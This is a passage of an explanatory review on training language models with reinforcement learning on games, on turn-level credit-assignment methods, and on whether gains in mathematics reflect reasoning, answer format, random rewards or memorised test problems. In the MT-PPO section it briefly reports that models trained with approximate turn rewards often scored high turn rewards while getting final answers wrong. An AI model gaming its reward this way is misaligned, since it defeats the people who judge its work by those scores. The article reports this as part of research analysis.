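To look for the cause, Hwang and colleagues trained two of the models on 1,000 examples of reasoning from OpenAI's o3 and then repeated the reinforcement learning. The models wrote fuller analyses but levelled off at about the same point, and Llama got worse. The style of reasoning was therefore probably not the cause.

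A more basic test checked whether the models could predict the position after a move, which they must do to work out the move's consequences. Given a position and one to five legal moves, they had to write down the resulting position, and all of them scored 0.0 percent. When they had to pick the better of two moves, the versions trained to follow instructions scored between 52.0 and 53.7 percent, barely above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

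The score of zero probably exaggerates the weakness. Standard chess notation for a position also records castling rights and move counts, so one wrong character there fails an answer that places every piece correctly. The near-random choice between two moves is stronger evidence of weakness. The models were tested before reinforcement learning, so neither result shows how much the training improved their grasp of the board.

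### Does reinforcement learning only amplify?

Hwang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly amplifies abilities that a model gained in pretraining, its initial training on large amounts of text. On this view, reinforcement learning works for mathematics but stalls in chess because the models saw a lot of mathematics and very little chess in pretraining.

Much of the evidence for this view uses a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reviews the debate and cites a 2025 result by Yue and colleagues, in which base models caught up with their reinforcement-trained versions once both had enough attempts. The arithmetic is simple. If a base model solves a problem on 2 percent of attempts, its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is

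$$1-(1-0.02)^{256}\approx 0.994.$$

Suppose a model rarely solves a problem before training and solves it half the time afterward. The trained model will look far better on the first attempt but no better after 256 attempts, because training has only made a rare solution more common.

Pass@k is almost useless for small games. If one of seven legal moves is best, a player choosing at random will find it at least once in 32 attempts 99 percent of the time, so pass@k would credit even a random player with perfect tic-tac-toe. An agent in a game also gets only one attempt at each move, so most of what people want from training is to make rare good moves common, even if that counts as only amplifying an existing ability.

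*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained language models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, then on artificial examples of reasoning, and finally by reinforcement learning on puzzles. In a follow-up test on mathematics, the models with longer pretraining improved faster under reinforcement learning and reached higher final scores. This supports the idea that pretraining determines how much a model gains from later training, but it doesn't show that the later training adds nothing of its own.

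By contrast, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the apparent ceiling to a gap in the training signal. Training gets no signal from problems on which every attempt fails, and those are exactly the problems that require new reasoning. The paper argues that training on problems in a suitable order can take a model beyond what its base version could do. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* also concludes, from experiments on hard competition problems, that training does more than amplify what the base model already does. In the words of its subtitle, training adds "a few decisions the base model would not make".

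The missing signal can't fully explain the results in chess, because Hwang and colleagues supplied one with a dense reward and their models still levelled off. Reinforcement learning doesn't always require prior knowledge either, since AlphaZero learned chess from random weights. But AlphaZero had a purpose-built network, a search program and an enormous number of games, whereas Hwang and colleagues' models saw 19,200 positions. The evidence best supports the narrower claim that, at the scale of these experiments, reinforcement learning improves a language model most where the model can already do some of the task.

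Supplying the missing knowledge first does seem to help. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model supervised training on chess before reinforcement learning, and it then played better than the leading open reasoning models. Of the kinds of supervised data they compared, training the model to name the best move directly gave the strongest play, but after reinforcement learning its written reasoning no longer agreed with the moves it chose. Training on sequences of several moves gave comparable strength, more stable reinforcement learning, and reasoning that matched the moves. Two models can therefore have about equally high ratings even though only one gives reasons consistent with its play.

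### How frontier models play

Rada and Lisý tested three frontier models, which are much larger than the small models in these training experiments. For tic-tac-toe and Nim, they scored each move against an exact solver and left out positions where every legal move is equally good, such as the lost position above. Connect Four was too large to score this way, so the models played against a tree-search program that runs 5,000 simulations per move.

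| Model | Optimal moves, tic-tac-toe | Games lost to a perfect player, of 100 | Average moves before losing, Connect Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1% | 4 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 0 | 13.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.7% | 9 | 6.2 |

The tic-tac-toe scores are far above those of the small trained models, and they stay high when the game is disguised. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes in any of the four disguised versions, including a story about crossing a river in three jumps. GPT-5.4 stayed above 97 percent in all of them, but wrote about 3,600 tokens per move for the river story, compared with 800 for the ordinary game. The extra tokens suggest that the model works out its moves as it plays, and Rada and Lisý interpret this as reasoning more than recall. But a model could also use the extra tokens to translate the story back into tic-tac-toe and then play from memory.

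The same models' perfect play at Nim is little evidence that they plan, because a player who knows the exclusive-or rule can play perfectly without considering the opponent's replies.

Connect Four is a better test because it has no comparably simple rule and too many positions to memorise. The models won every game against a random player but lost quickly to the search program. GLM-5.2 lost after about six of its own moves, when the board was still mostly empty. The search program is strong but imperfect, so a player who reliably looked a few moves ahead should have lasted longer.

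Yet some frontier models now play respectable chess, a much harder game. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had several models play 32 games each against chess programs of varying strength. They estimated ratings of 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the scale of the chess site Lichess, where the median grandmaster is rated 2730.

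Each model also had to write out the best line of play for both sides in 1,000 tactical puzzles, and a chess engine checked every move. Gemini's first move was sound in 82.5 percent of the puzzles, and its whole line was sound in 66.9 percent. In about a fifth of the puzzles where its first move was sound, it made a mistake later in the line. Of the results here on existing language models, this comes closest to measuring lookahead directly, because many of the puzzles begin with a sacrifice that makes sense only because of the moves that follow.

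Gemini 3.1 Pro plays chess at a rating of 2201 but won no games of Connect Four against tree search. The opponents differ, and the samples are small. Still, a general ability to search ahead should help in both games, and Connect Four has simpler rules and at most seven legal moves per turn. Chess has a far larger literature, with millions of recorded games and annotations. The contrast fits the view that a language model's lookahead depends heavily on knowledge of the particular game.

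### Planning outside the language model

One way around this weakness is to have an ordinary program do the looking ahead. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a written description of a game's rules, along with records of five games of random play. Gemini wrote a Python program that lists the legal moves, updates the board and detects the end of the game. The researchers tested the program against the recorded games and sent any errors back to Gemini to correct. Monte Carlo tree search then used the finished program to choose moves, running 1,000 simulations for each move.

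For tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, Gemini needed only two calls to produce a program that made no errors on 10,000 test transitions. A modified chess that the researchers had invented took about five. Lehrach and colleagues then had this system play Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves, for 100 games from each seat:

| Game | Wins for the search system, moving first and second | Wins by forfeit |
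|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 and 0 (the rest drawn) | 0 |
| Connect Four | 100 and 100 | 3 |
| Enlarged tic-tac-toe | 89 and 93 | 0 |
| Modified chess | 100 and 100 | 189 |
| Backgammon | 100 and 100 | 200 |

The last two rows are little evidence about planning, because Gemini lost nearly all of those games by naming an illegal move or no move, and the software did not show it which moves were legal. Connect Four is more informative, because there Gemini knew the rules but lacked the search. It wrote the rules as a program without error and almost always moved legally, but it lost every game to a search that used that program.

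The method works only where a program can capture the rules. For gin rummy, a card game with a complicated scoring procedure, the program still got about a quarter of the test transitions wrong after 500 calls to Gemini.

Bhaskar and colleagues took a different approach with Queen, a system with about four billion parameters and a rating of 2697. Queen joins a small language model to Leela, a chess network that plays at a nearly superhuman level without search. The language model has access to Leela's activations at every word it writes. The researchers first trained the connection with questions about the board, such as which pieces attack a square after a given series of moves. This is the skill that Hwang and colleagues found missing. They then trained the model to explain moves by imitating 15,000 explanations from GPT-5.6 Sol. This stage brought its rating to 1782.

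The rest of the improvement came from seven rounds of distillation, with no reinforcement learning. In each round, the model proposed three moves for a position and explained the positions they led to. A chess engine caught bad moves, and another language model merged the three explanations into one account of why the best move was best. Queen then trained on these accounts so it could produce in one pass what had previously taken several. Some of the lookahead therefore happened during training, with help from the engine and the other language model.

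The language model's strength after the imitation stage depended on both Leela and the questions about the board. When Bhaskar and colleagues removed Leela and gave the same language model the board as text, it lost all 32 games, for a rating of 514 on their scale, compared with 1782 for the version with Leela. It found a sound first move in 9.7 percent of the tactical puzzles, compared with 73.9 percent with Leela. A version that kept Leela but left out the questions about the board also lost all 32 games, and it found a sound first move in only 1.3 percent of the puzzles. They didn't run the later rounds without Leela, so nobody knows how much distillation alone would have improved the weaker version.

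Queen doesn't simply copy Leela's choices. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, it chose a different move from Leela 53.8 percent of the time. But choosing differently among nearly equal moves loses little, so this doesn't show that Queen judges the positions independently. Its explanations are weaker than its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, gave Queen 2.76 out of 5 for using chess concepts correctly and its own explanations 3.61, although Queen is rated more than 600 points higher at chess. Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that false descriptions of tactics survive the merging step and pass from one round of training to the next.

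## Does credit assignment that works in short games work in long tasks?

Hwang and colleagues used a strong chess network to score every move their models made. Most training on games has only the final result to learn from, so the training method must work out which turns caused it. Researchers have proposed many ways to do this, and most use something that is easy to get in small games.

### One lost game

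X opens a game of tic-tac-toe at square 1, O replies at 2, X plays 7, O blocks at 4, X plays 5, O blocks at 9, and X wins at 3:

```
X O X
O X 6
X 8 O
```

O lost this game with its first reply. Only the centre draws against a corner opening, so X could force a win after O played 2. Every legal move was already losing when O played 4 and 9. The first reply therefore lowered O's minimax value by one point, from a draw to a loss, and the other two moves didn't change it.

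Suppose O is a language model that replies to this opening by taking the centre in 80 percent of games. It draws all of those games and loses the rest. Its average return is -0.2. With this average as the baseline, the lost game has an advantage of -1 - (-0.2) = -0.8. Whole-episode training applies this advantage to every token in all three of O's turns.

| O's move | Minimax | Whole episode | Change in the model's own expected return |
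|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | -1 | -0.8 | -0.8 |
| 4 | 0 | -0.8 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | -0.8 | 0 |

The last column shows the values that training would ideally use. The first reply was a blunder that lowered the model's expected result from -0.2 to -1. The whole-episode penalty is exactly right for that move but wrong for the two that followed.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, a paper on training agents over many turns, split the whole-episode signal at any turn into three parts:

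$$R-\mathbb{E}[R] = \underbrace{R-Q(s,a)}_{\text{later chance}} + \underbrace{Q(s,a)-V(s)}_{\text{this turn}} + \underbrace{V(s)-\mathbb{E}[R]}_{\text{earlier turns}}.$$

Here $V(s)$ is the model's expected return from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is its expected return after taking action $a$ there. For O's move to 4, the first two parts are zero and the third is -0.8, so the model is penalized for an earlier mistake.

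### Why averaging still finds the blunder

Over 100 such games, the model takes the centre about 80 times, with an advantage of +0.2 each time, and plays elsewhere about 20 times, with an advantage of -0.8. The updates make the centre more likely and the other replies less likely, as they should.

On O's second turn in the lost games, every move gets -0.8. If each option loses probability in proportion to how often the model chooses it, these changes cancel out on average, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't bias the gradient. Given enough games, whole-episode credit therefore moves the model in the right direction. In a small batch, it may still discourage a sensible block because the model happened to make it in a game it had already lost.

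The number of episodes needed to detect the effect of one turn grows with the number of turns. The variance of the return is the sum of the squared effects of all the turns and of chance. When $K$ turns matter equally, each can explain at most $1/K$ of that variance, so detecting one turn's effect takes roughly $K$ times as many episodes as it would if that turn decided everything. Going from 5 turns, the limit in RAGEN, to 50 would take about ten times as many episodes, each up to ten times as long. Real tasks can require fewer episodes than this when a few turns decide the result, because the effects of those turns are easier to detect.

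### A reward for each turn

The most direct remedy is to reward good turns immediately. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents*, call their version MT-PPO. It keeps PPO's critic, which predicts a value $V_t$ at each token, and computes an error at each token:

$$\delta_t=\begin{cases}R^O-V_t & \text{at the last token of the episode}\\ R^I+\gamma V_{t+1}-V_t & \text{at the last token of an earlier turn}\\ \gamma V_{t+1}-V_t & \text{elsewhere.}\end{cases}$$

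$R^O$ is the reward for the outcome, $R^I$ is the reward for the turn, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor of at most 1 that shrinks later rewards. The advantage of a token is the sum of its own error and all later ones, with weights that shrink by a factor of $\gamma\lambda$ per token:

$$A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2}+\cdots$$

Wei and colleagues tested MT-PPO on six-by-six Sokoban puzzles with one box, using a three-billion-parameter model that can read images. The model had three turns of up to three actions each. It received 10 for solving the puzzle, 1 for pushing the box onto a target and 0.5 for a well-formed response, and lost 0.1 for each step that left the puzzle unsolved. After 300 training steps, MT-PPO solved 65.6 percent of the test puzzles. PPO solved 50.8 percent when it received the sum of the same rewards at the end, and 38.3 percent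 with only the outcome reward. GRPO solved 25.8 and 7.8 percent under the same two conditions.

The increase from 50.8 to 65.6 percent is the best evidence for turn-level credit, because only the timing of the rewards changed. But with one box, pushing it onto the target also solves the puzzle, so the box reward arrives too late to guide earlier turns. Only the rewards for format and for finishing quickly distinguish those turns. MT-PPO may therefore have taught the model to write usable actions more than to look ahead. The share of actions that Wei and colleagues count as effective also rose, from 84.5 to 98.7 percent.

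MT-PPO relies on exact values in the loose sense that the game program can score a turn immediately and without error. No such program exists for web search, where a useful query may not look useful until later. Wei and colleagues therefore had another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, compare each turn with the known answer and score its format, the relevance of what it found and the number of searches so far. Average accuracy on seven question sets rose from 43.2 percent with PPO and an outcome reward to 44.7 percent with MT-PPO.

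Approximate turn rewards can also do harm. In another version, Wei and colleagues trained on each turn of an episode separately. With turn rewards, average accuracy was only 29.3 percent, and the models often earned high turn rewards while getting the final answer wrong.

Turn rewards are harder to use with GRPO, because it has no critic and must compare several responses at each turn. Each response leads to a new state that needs its own group. With groups of $G$ responses and $K$ turns, this takes $G^{K-1}$ episodes. For groups of eight, two turns take 8 episodes and five turns take 4,096. The method raised the average score for exactly correct answers from 0.33 to 0.50 in a two-turn search task, but it depends on very short episodes.

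### A value for each turn

A critic can also assign credit without turn rewards, by estimating how much each turn changed the expected result. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, argue that critics for language-model agents usually work at the wrong scale. A critic that predicts a value at every token must handle two very different kinds of change, because the text grows one token at a time while the model writes but by a whole block when the environment responds.

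Turn-PPO treats a complete response as one action. The critic makes one prediction per turn, after reading the environment's latest message, and the basic advantage of turn $n$ is

$$A_n=\begin{cases}\gamma V_{n+1}-V_n & \text{for earlier turns}\\ r-V_N & \text{for the last turn, with final reward } r.\end{cases}$$

In the lost game, a perfect critic would predict returns of -0.2, -1 and -1 before O's three turns. Without discounting, the advantages are -0.8, 0 and 0, so training correctly penalizes only the first move.

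Counting steps in turns rather than tokens also makes discounting practical. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward four turns away keeps 96 percent of its value, while one 1,000 tokens away keeps about 0.004 percent, so token-level critics have to omit discounting. The model does the same computation in Turn-PPO as in token-level PPO.

On Sokoban, Turn-PPO earned an average reward of 2.29 with a three-billion-parameter model, compared with 1.93 for token-level PPO, and 3.74 compared with 2.90 with a seven-billion-parameter model. GRPO training crashed for both models. On WebShop, the simulated shopping site, the gains over token-level PPO were only 0.01 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. But if a solved puzzle is worth about 10 points, as in the RAGEN software that Li and colleagues built on, the Sokoban gains correspond to only about four and eight more solved puzzles per hundred, which is closer to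 the WebShop gains than the raw rewards suggest.

Turn-PPO relies mainly on episodes being short. The result comes within a few turns of any given position, so the critic soon learns how such positions turn out. Longer text makes this learning harder. On WebShop with Turn-PPO, a version of Qwen3 scored 0.55 when it reasoned at length and 0.80 with long reasoning switched off.

Critics can also evaluate individual steps poorly. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) tested them on a model's multi-step solutions to mathematics problems. The critics did barely better than chance at comparing alternative next steps.

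### Returning to an earlier state

VinePPO replaces the critic's guess with a measurement. It goes back to an intermediate state $s$, has the model finish the task $K$ times from there, and averages the returns:

$$\hat V(s)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}R(\eta_k),$$

where $\eta_k$ is one of the replays. The advantage of a step is then $r+\gamma\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t)$, with the same value for all the tokens in the step. The replays serve only to estimate values, and the model does not train on them.

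In the lost game, ten replays from the board before O's first reply might give eight draws and two losses, for a value of -0.2. Ten replays from the board after that reply would all end in losses, for a value of -1. The difference is again -0.8. Replays from later boards would also all end in losses, so O's other moves would get zero credit.

VinePPO was more accurate than PPO and GRPO on two sets of mathematics problems, and it passed their best results in as little as a third of the time. Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that most steps in a solution barely changed the chance of success, so giving every step equal credit wastes much of the signal.

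VinePPO relies on being able to return easily to an intermediate state. A program can restore a tic-tac-toe board instantly, and it can restore a half-written solution by giving the model the same text again. Kazemnejad and colleagues note that such resets are rare in reinforcement learning generally, where standard software often restarts a task only from the beginning. An agent that has bought something on a real website or sent an email cannot return to the state before it acted.

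Replays also require much more computation in long episodes, even when resets require none. Running ten replays from the start of each turn in a 5-turn episode takes up to 150 turns, because replays that start later are shorter. The same procedure takes up to 12,750 turns in a 50-turn episode.

*TSR* uses resets differently, to find better episodes to train on. In its most successful version, called beam search, the program keeps two partial episodes at a time. On each turn it has the model propose four actions between them, tries each one, scores the results, and keeps the best two. The model then trains on the finished episodes with an ordinary update rule. The simpler best-of-N version plays 32 whole episodes from each starting state and keeps the 16 with the highest returns. These are the success rates for a three-billion-parameter model, averaged over three runs:

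| Task | No search | Best-of-N | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 43.7% | 47.7% | 52.3% |
| FrozenLake | 48.7% | 51.0% | 60.7% |
| WebShop | 70.3% | 73.3% | 85.3% |

The largest gain is on WebShop, the shopping site, so the method isn't limited to toy puzzles. But beam search has to return to earlier states, and WebShop is a simulator that the program can restore to an earlier page as easily as a game board. Beam search also needs a score for every partial episode. Sokoban's own rewards provide this score, but for FrozenLake and WebShop the researchers used additional scores based on the state or on progress toward the goal. Best-of-N needs neither resets nor intermediate scores, and it gained 3 points on WebShop, compared with 15 for beam search.

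Extra computation alone doesn't explain the benefit. On FrozenLake, sampling four times as many ordinary episodes raised success only from 48.7 to 49.8 percent. But too much search lowered success, which fell to 45.1 percent with 30 partial episodes at a time instead of two, because the training episodes no longer resembled anything the model would do on its own.

### Waiting for the same state to come up again

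If a program can't return to a state, it can wait until several episodes pass through the same one. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a method called GiGPO. Like GRPO, GiGPO starts with a group of episodes from the same initial state. It then looks for states that occur more than once, within or across episodes, and collects the actions the model took in each of those states.

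Each action gets the discounted return that followed it, $R_t=\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}r_k$. GiGPO subtracts the average for all actions from the same state, and may also divide by the standard deviation, to get the step's advantage $A^S$. It then combines this with the whole-episode advantage $A^E$. *State2State* (2026), a paper on an extra stage of training for agents, gives the formula as

$$A=A^E+\omega A^S,$$

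where $\omega$ sets the weight of the step-level part.

Suppose the model plays O in ten tic-tac-toe games that begin with X at 1, and replies in the centre eight times and elsewhere twice. All ten replies come from the same board, so a losing reply has a step advantage of -0.8 if we only subtract the average. O's later moves in the lost games have a step advantage of zero because they can't change the result. With $\omega=1$, the combined advantages of O's three moves in a lost game are -1.6, -0.8 and -0.8. GiGPO doubles the penalty for the losing reply but keeps the undeserved penalties for the other two moves.

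Feng and colleagues illustrate the method with a page of search results in WebShop. In one episode, the agent clicks the wrong product, goes back, clicks the right one and succeeds. In another, it moves from the same page to the next page of results and fails. If buying takes one more step after the right click and $\gamma=0.95$, the right click has a return of 0.95, the wrong click 0.86, and the move to the next page 0. Subtracting the average gives advantages of +0.35, +0.25 and -0.60. The order is correct, but training still encourages the wrong click because the agent recovered from it.

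GiGPO relies on recurring states, which are common in small games. Tic-tac-toe has only 72 boards with two marks, and a Sokoban player who walks in a circle returns to the same position. Larger tasks have fewer exact repeats. In *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026) counted repeated states in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating an object and putting it away. At 30 to 36 percent of steps, the state matched no other, so GiGPO gave those steps no step-level signal.

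Their method, ProxMO, accepts approximate matches. It measures how similar two states' descriptions are by the words they share, giving more weight to unusual words. From these similarities it computes weights and a baseline:

$$w_{ij}=\frac{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(i,j)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(i,k)/\tau}},\qquad A^S_i=R_i-\sum_j w_{ij}R_j.$$

With $\tau=0.1$, close matches get most of the weight. If a state has one neighbour with a similarity of 0.9 and another with 0.5, the weights are 0.73 for the state itself, 0.27 for the close neighbour and 0.005 for the distant one. The state's own return makes up most of its baseline, so a state unlike all the others still gets almost no signal.

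Both methods did well outside board games. Fang and colleagues compared them with GRPO and report these success rates, averaged over three seeds:

| Model size and task | Untrained | GRPO | GiGPO | ProxMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, household | 4.1% | 70.3% | 85.2% | 90.6% |
| 1.5 billion, shopping | 6.3% | 52.2% | 62.3% | 67.1% |
| 7 billion, household | 16.2% | 79.8% | 89.5% | 94.5% |
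| 7 billion, shopping | 8.4% | 67.2% | 74.8% | 76.5% |

ProxMO also adjusts the whole-episode advantage for task difficulty, but by at most 2.3 percent at the published settings. Approximate matching therefore probably accounts for most of the improvement over GiGPO. When Fang and colleagues removed each part in turn, performance fell more without the matching than without the difficulty adjustment.

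These tasks still have some of the convenience of a game, because every episode in a group begins in the same simulated house or with the same shopping request, and the site's contents don't change between attempts. On a live website, even two visits to the same page might not match exactly. Approximate matching can help there if similar text describes similar situations. That assumption is reasonable for descriptions of a kitchen, but it would fail for a tic-tac-toe board printed as rows of X's and O's, because two boards can have the same marks in different places, and one may be a draw while the other is lost.

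### The few tokens that carry the move

The methods so far assign credit among turns. Within a turn, most of the tokens are reasoning, and only a few name the action. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of action tokens before training. In Sokoban, a three-billion-parameter model wrote an average of 202 tokens per response, of which 3.9 percent named the action. In WebShop, the share was 7.3 percent.

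Their method, ActFocus, leaves the advantages alone but changes how much each token counts in the update. The weight of token $t$ is

$$w_t=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{for reasoning}\\ 1+\beta\,\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\dfrac{E_t-\mu_E}{\sigma_E}\right) & \text{for the action.}\end{cases}$$

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\mu_E$ and $\sigma_E$ are the mean and standard deviation of $E_t$ over the batch's action tokens. The quantity $E_t$, called energy, comes from the raw scores $f_{t,v}$ that an unchanging copy of the model gives each possible next token $v$:

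$$E_t=-\log\sum_v e^{f_{t,v}}.$$

He et al. interpret high energy as uncertainty. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=1$, an action token counts about 15 times as much as a reasoning token. In a typical Sokoban response, this raises the action's share of the total weight from 4 percent to about 38 percent.

With PPO, ActFocus raised the three-billion-parameter model's success on Sokoban from 26.2 to 37.5 percent. On WebShop, the share of purchases that matched the request rose from 22.7 to 36.7 percent. A half-billion-parameter model improved from 16.2 to 81.4 percent on four-by-four Sudoku. (The starting figures for Sokoban and WebShop are far below those in *TSR*, so the two papers' scores are not comparable.)

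The case for using energy is weaker than the case for giving actions more weight. In Sokoban, the average energy of the action tokens correlated at 0.54 with the variation in returns between attempts at the same puzzle, while the energy of the reasoning barely correlated with it. The reasoning can still matter, since it can determine which action the model writes. Energy is also an indirect measure of uncertainty, because adding the same amount to all the raw scores changes the energy but not the probabilities. Still, energy worked better in practice than entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, which gave 30.9 percent on WebShop.

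ActFocus needs no resets, repeated states or exact values, but it does rely on another feature of small games, which is that actions are short and a program can tell exactly where they begin and end. WebShop's actions are also short, but choosing them takes more work, such as rewording searches and comparing products. When He and colleagues gave the reasoning no weight, training on WebShop eventually collapsed. The best $\alpha$ was 0.1 in Sokoban and 0.3 in WebShop. For an agent that writes software, the action can be hundreds of lines of code, so marking it as the action would do little to identify the line that caused a failure.

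### What changes as episodes get longer

Li and colleagues report in the RTPO paper that models which improve on short workflows often get worse as the number of turns increases. They blame weak credit assignment and two other problems. One is that software often shortens the history an agent reads during an episode but uses the full history to update the model, so the model trains on text that was missing when the agent acted. The other is that short episodes finish early and are used to update the model while longer ones are still running, so the long episodes come from an outdated version.

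Reverse-Turn Policy Optimization, or RTPO, tackles all three by training backwards:

1. The model plays one complete episode, and the program saves the state before every turn.
2. Starting from the last saved state, the model produces several alternative responses. Each one's advantage is its final reward minus the group's average.
3. The program updates the model, moves back one turn, and repeats the process. The updated model plays the rest of each new episode.

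In the lost game, O would first try alternatives to 9 and then to 4. All of them lose, so their advantages are zero. It would then try alternatives to 2 and find that only the centre draws. Like VinePPO, RTPO relies on free resets. It also needs episodes short enough to replay from every turn.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems with a calculation tool and to answer questions with web search. The average score over eight benchmarks was 37.0 before training, 53.7 with GRPO, 57.7 with a turn-by-turn method called SeeUPO, and 61.7 with RTPO. RTPO therefore led GRPO by 8.0 points and SeeUPO by 4.0. The paper reports these leads as improvements of 21.5 and 10.8 percent, which it gets by subtracting each method's percentage gain over the untrained model from RTPO's.

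We can learn little about long tasks from the mathematics results. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the RTPO model used its tools only four times in all, so it must have answered most of them in a single turn. The two sets of search questions are more relevant, because the model used its tools much more there. GRPO raised the average on the six mathematics sets from 30.2 to 52.4, but on the search questions it raised the average only from 57.2 to 57.6, while RTPO reached 64.6. This fits the claim that whole-episode credit helps less when there are more turns, though the mathematics and search questions also differ in subject and difficulty. The main results don't compare the same task at several lengths, which would be a much better test.

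Credit assignment may also be the smaller part of the problem. In a separate comparison on four mathematics sets, Li and colleagues gave every method the full history, which removes the mismatch between playing and training. SeeUPO's average rose from 48.8 to 76.3. RTPO's credit assignment scored 79.1, only one point more than the best alternative. Fixing the mismatch apparently helped far more than improving credit assignment, at least in problems with so few turns.

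The household tasks give clearer evidence that credit assignment matters more in longer episodes. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, the smaller model trained with GRPO succeeded on 80 percent of tasks that involved moving one object and 50 percent of those that involved moving two. Training with GiGPO raised these figures to 95.3 and 78.5 percent, so the gain was almost twice as large for two objects.

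But the same experiments also show that a simple reward at the end of an episode can produce large gains. ALFWorld episodes last up to 50 steps, and whole-episode GRPO raised the smaller model's success rate from 4.1 to 70.3 percent. The best turn-level method added another 20 points. For the larger model it added 15, so finer credit assignment may matter less as models improve, though two model sizes are too few to establish a trend. Episode length alone doesn't explain GRPO's failures. In the Turn-PPO experiments, GRPO crashed on Sokoban but trained successfully on WebShop with two of three model settings.

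Software tasks are even longer. Chen and colleagues' software-repair agents kept improving as their attempts grew to dozens of turns, so learning can continue well beyond the length of these games. Some models, such as the Claude model that converted Bun, finish long programming jobs. This is evidence that some training method works for tasks that long, but we can't tell from it how the developers assigned credit.

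## Do the gains on mathematics come from the games?

A whole training run has a credit problem of its own. A model plays several thousand games, its mathematics score rises, and researchers have to work out which part of the training was responsible. In SPIRAL, self-play on three small games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average over eight benchmarks by 10.5 points. The games may have taught the model to reason better, but there are rival explanations:

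- The model learned to write its answers in the format that the scoring program expects.
- It learned to write longer reasoning before it answers.
- It could already solve the problems, and training made it use that ability more often.
- It copied the reasoning of a stronger model, if the training included a teacher's games.

Several of these can be true at once, so experiments have to measure how much each one contributes.

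### Answers in the expected place

A scoring program has to find a model's final answer in the text before checking it. Many programs look for the answer in a box, a formatting command that frames a result. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example from a science test. Asked for a runner's average speed, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B ended its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." A version trained by reinforcement learning put the letter B in a box. Both were right, but a program that read only boxes marked the untrained model wrong.

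Lyu scored the outputs of four such pairs of models on three multiple-choice tests. The average gain from reinforcement learning was 22.5 points with public scoring programs, but 4.0 points when the same outputs were scored with a program that also recognized answers stated in ordinary sentences. A change in answer format therefore accounted for 82 percent of the reported gain.

On mathematics problems without answer options, the format gain was close to zero, because the untrained and trained models both boxed 96 to 97 percent of the answers that Lyu's program could read. This helps SPIRAL's case, because its average gain on the six mathematics sets is still 10.5 points without the multiple-choice tests, GPQA and MMLU-Pro. Liu and colleagues also showed the untrained model a few worked examples on those two tests, which should have taught it the format. But Lyu did not test any models trained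 on games, and one larger pair of models showed almost no format gain even on multiple choice, so the 82 percent doesn't carry over to other systems.

Prompt format can also make gains in mathematics look larger by lowering the starting score. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that Qwen2.5 models, before reinforcement learning, did much worse when the prompt used the official chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the reply. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the score it already had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers with official scores for the same models, and argue that some reported gains come from starting scores that were too low.

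### Better mathematics from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives surprising evidence that training can draw out skills a model already has. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on mathematics with GRPO, but with rewards assigned at random. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct.

Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right. Shao and colleagues trace their effect to GRPO's clipping, which limits how far one update can change a probability. Suppose the limit is 20 percent and the model takes some step with probability 0.9. Increases never reach the upper limit of 1.08, because a probability can't exceed 1, but decreases are clipped at 0.72. For a step with probability 0.1, the limits are 0.08 and 0.12, so neither direction has much of an advantage. Over many random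 updates, steps that were already likely tend to become more likely.

Qwen2.5-Math often writes program code as part of a solution and reasons through it without running it. When it was trained with spurious rewards, the share of its solutions with such code rose from 65 to over 90 percent. The same rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, which fits the idea that the benefit depends on what a model learned earlier.

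Wu and colleagues suspected a simpler cause, that Qwen had already seen the test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6 percent of the problems and correctly answered 53.6 percent of them, still seeing only the unfinished text. Llama 3.1 8B reproduced 3.8 percent and correctly answered 2.4 percent. Qwen could not complete any problems from a newer set.

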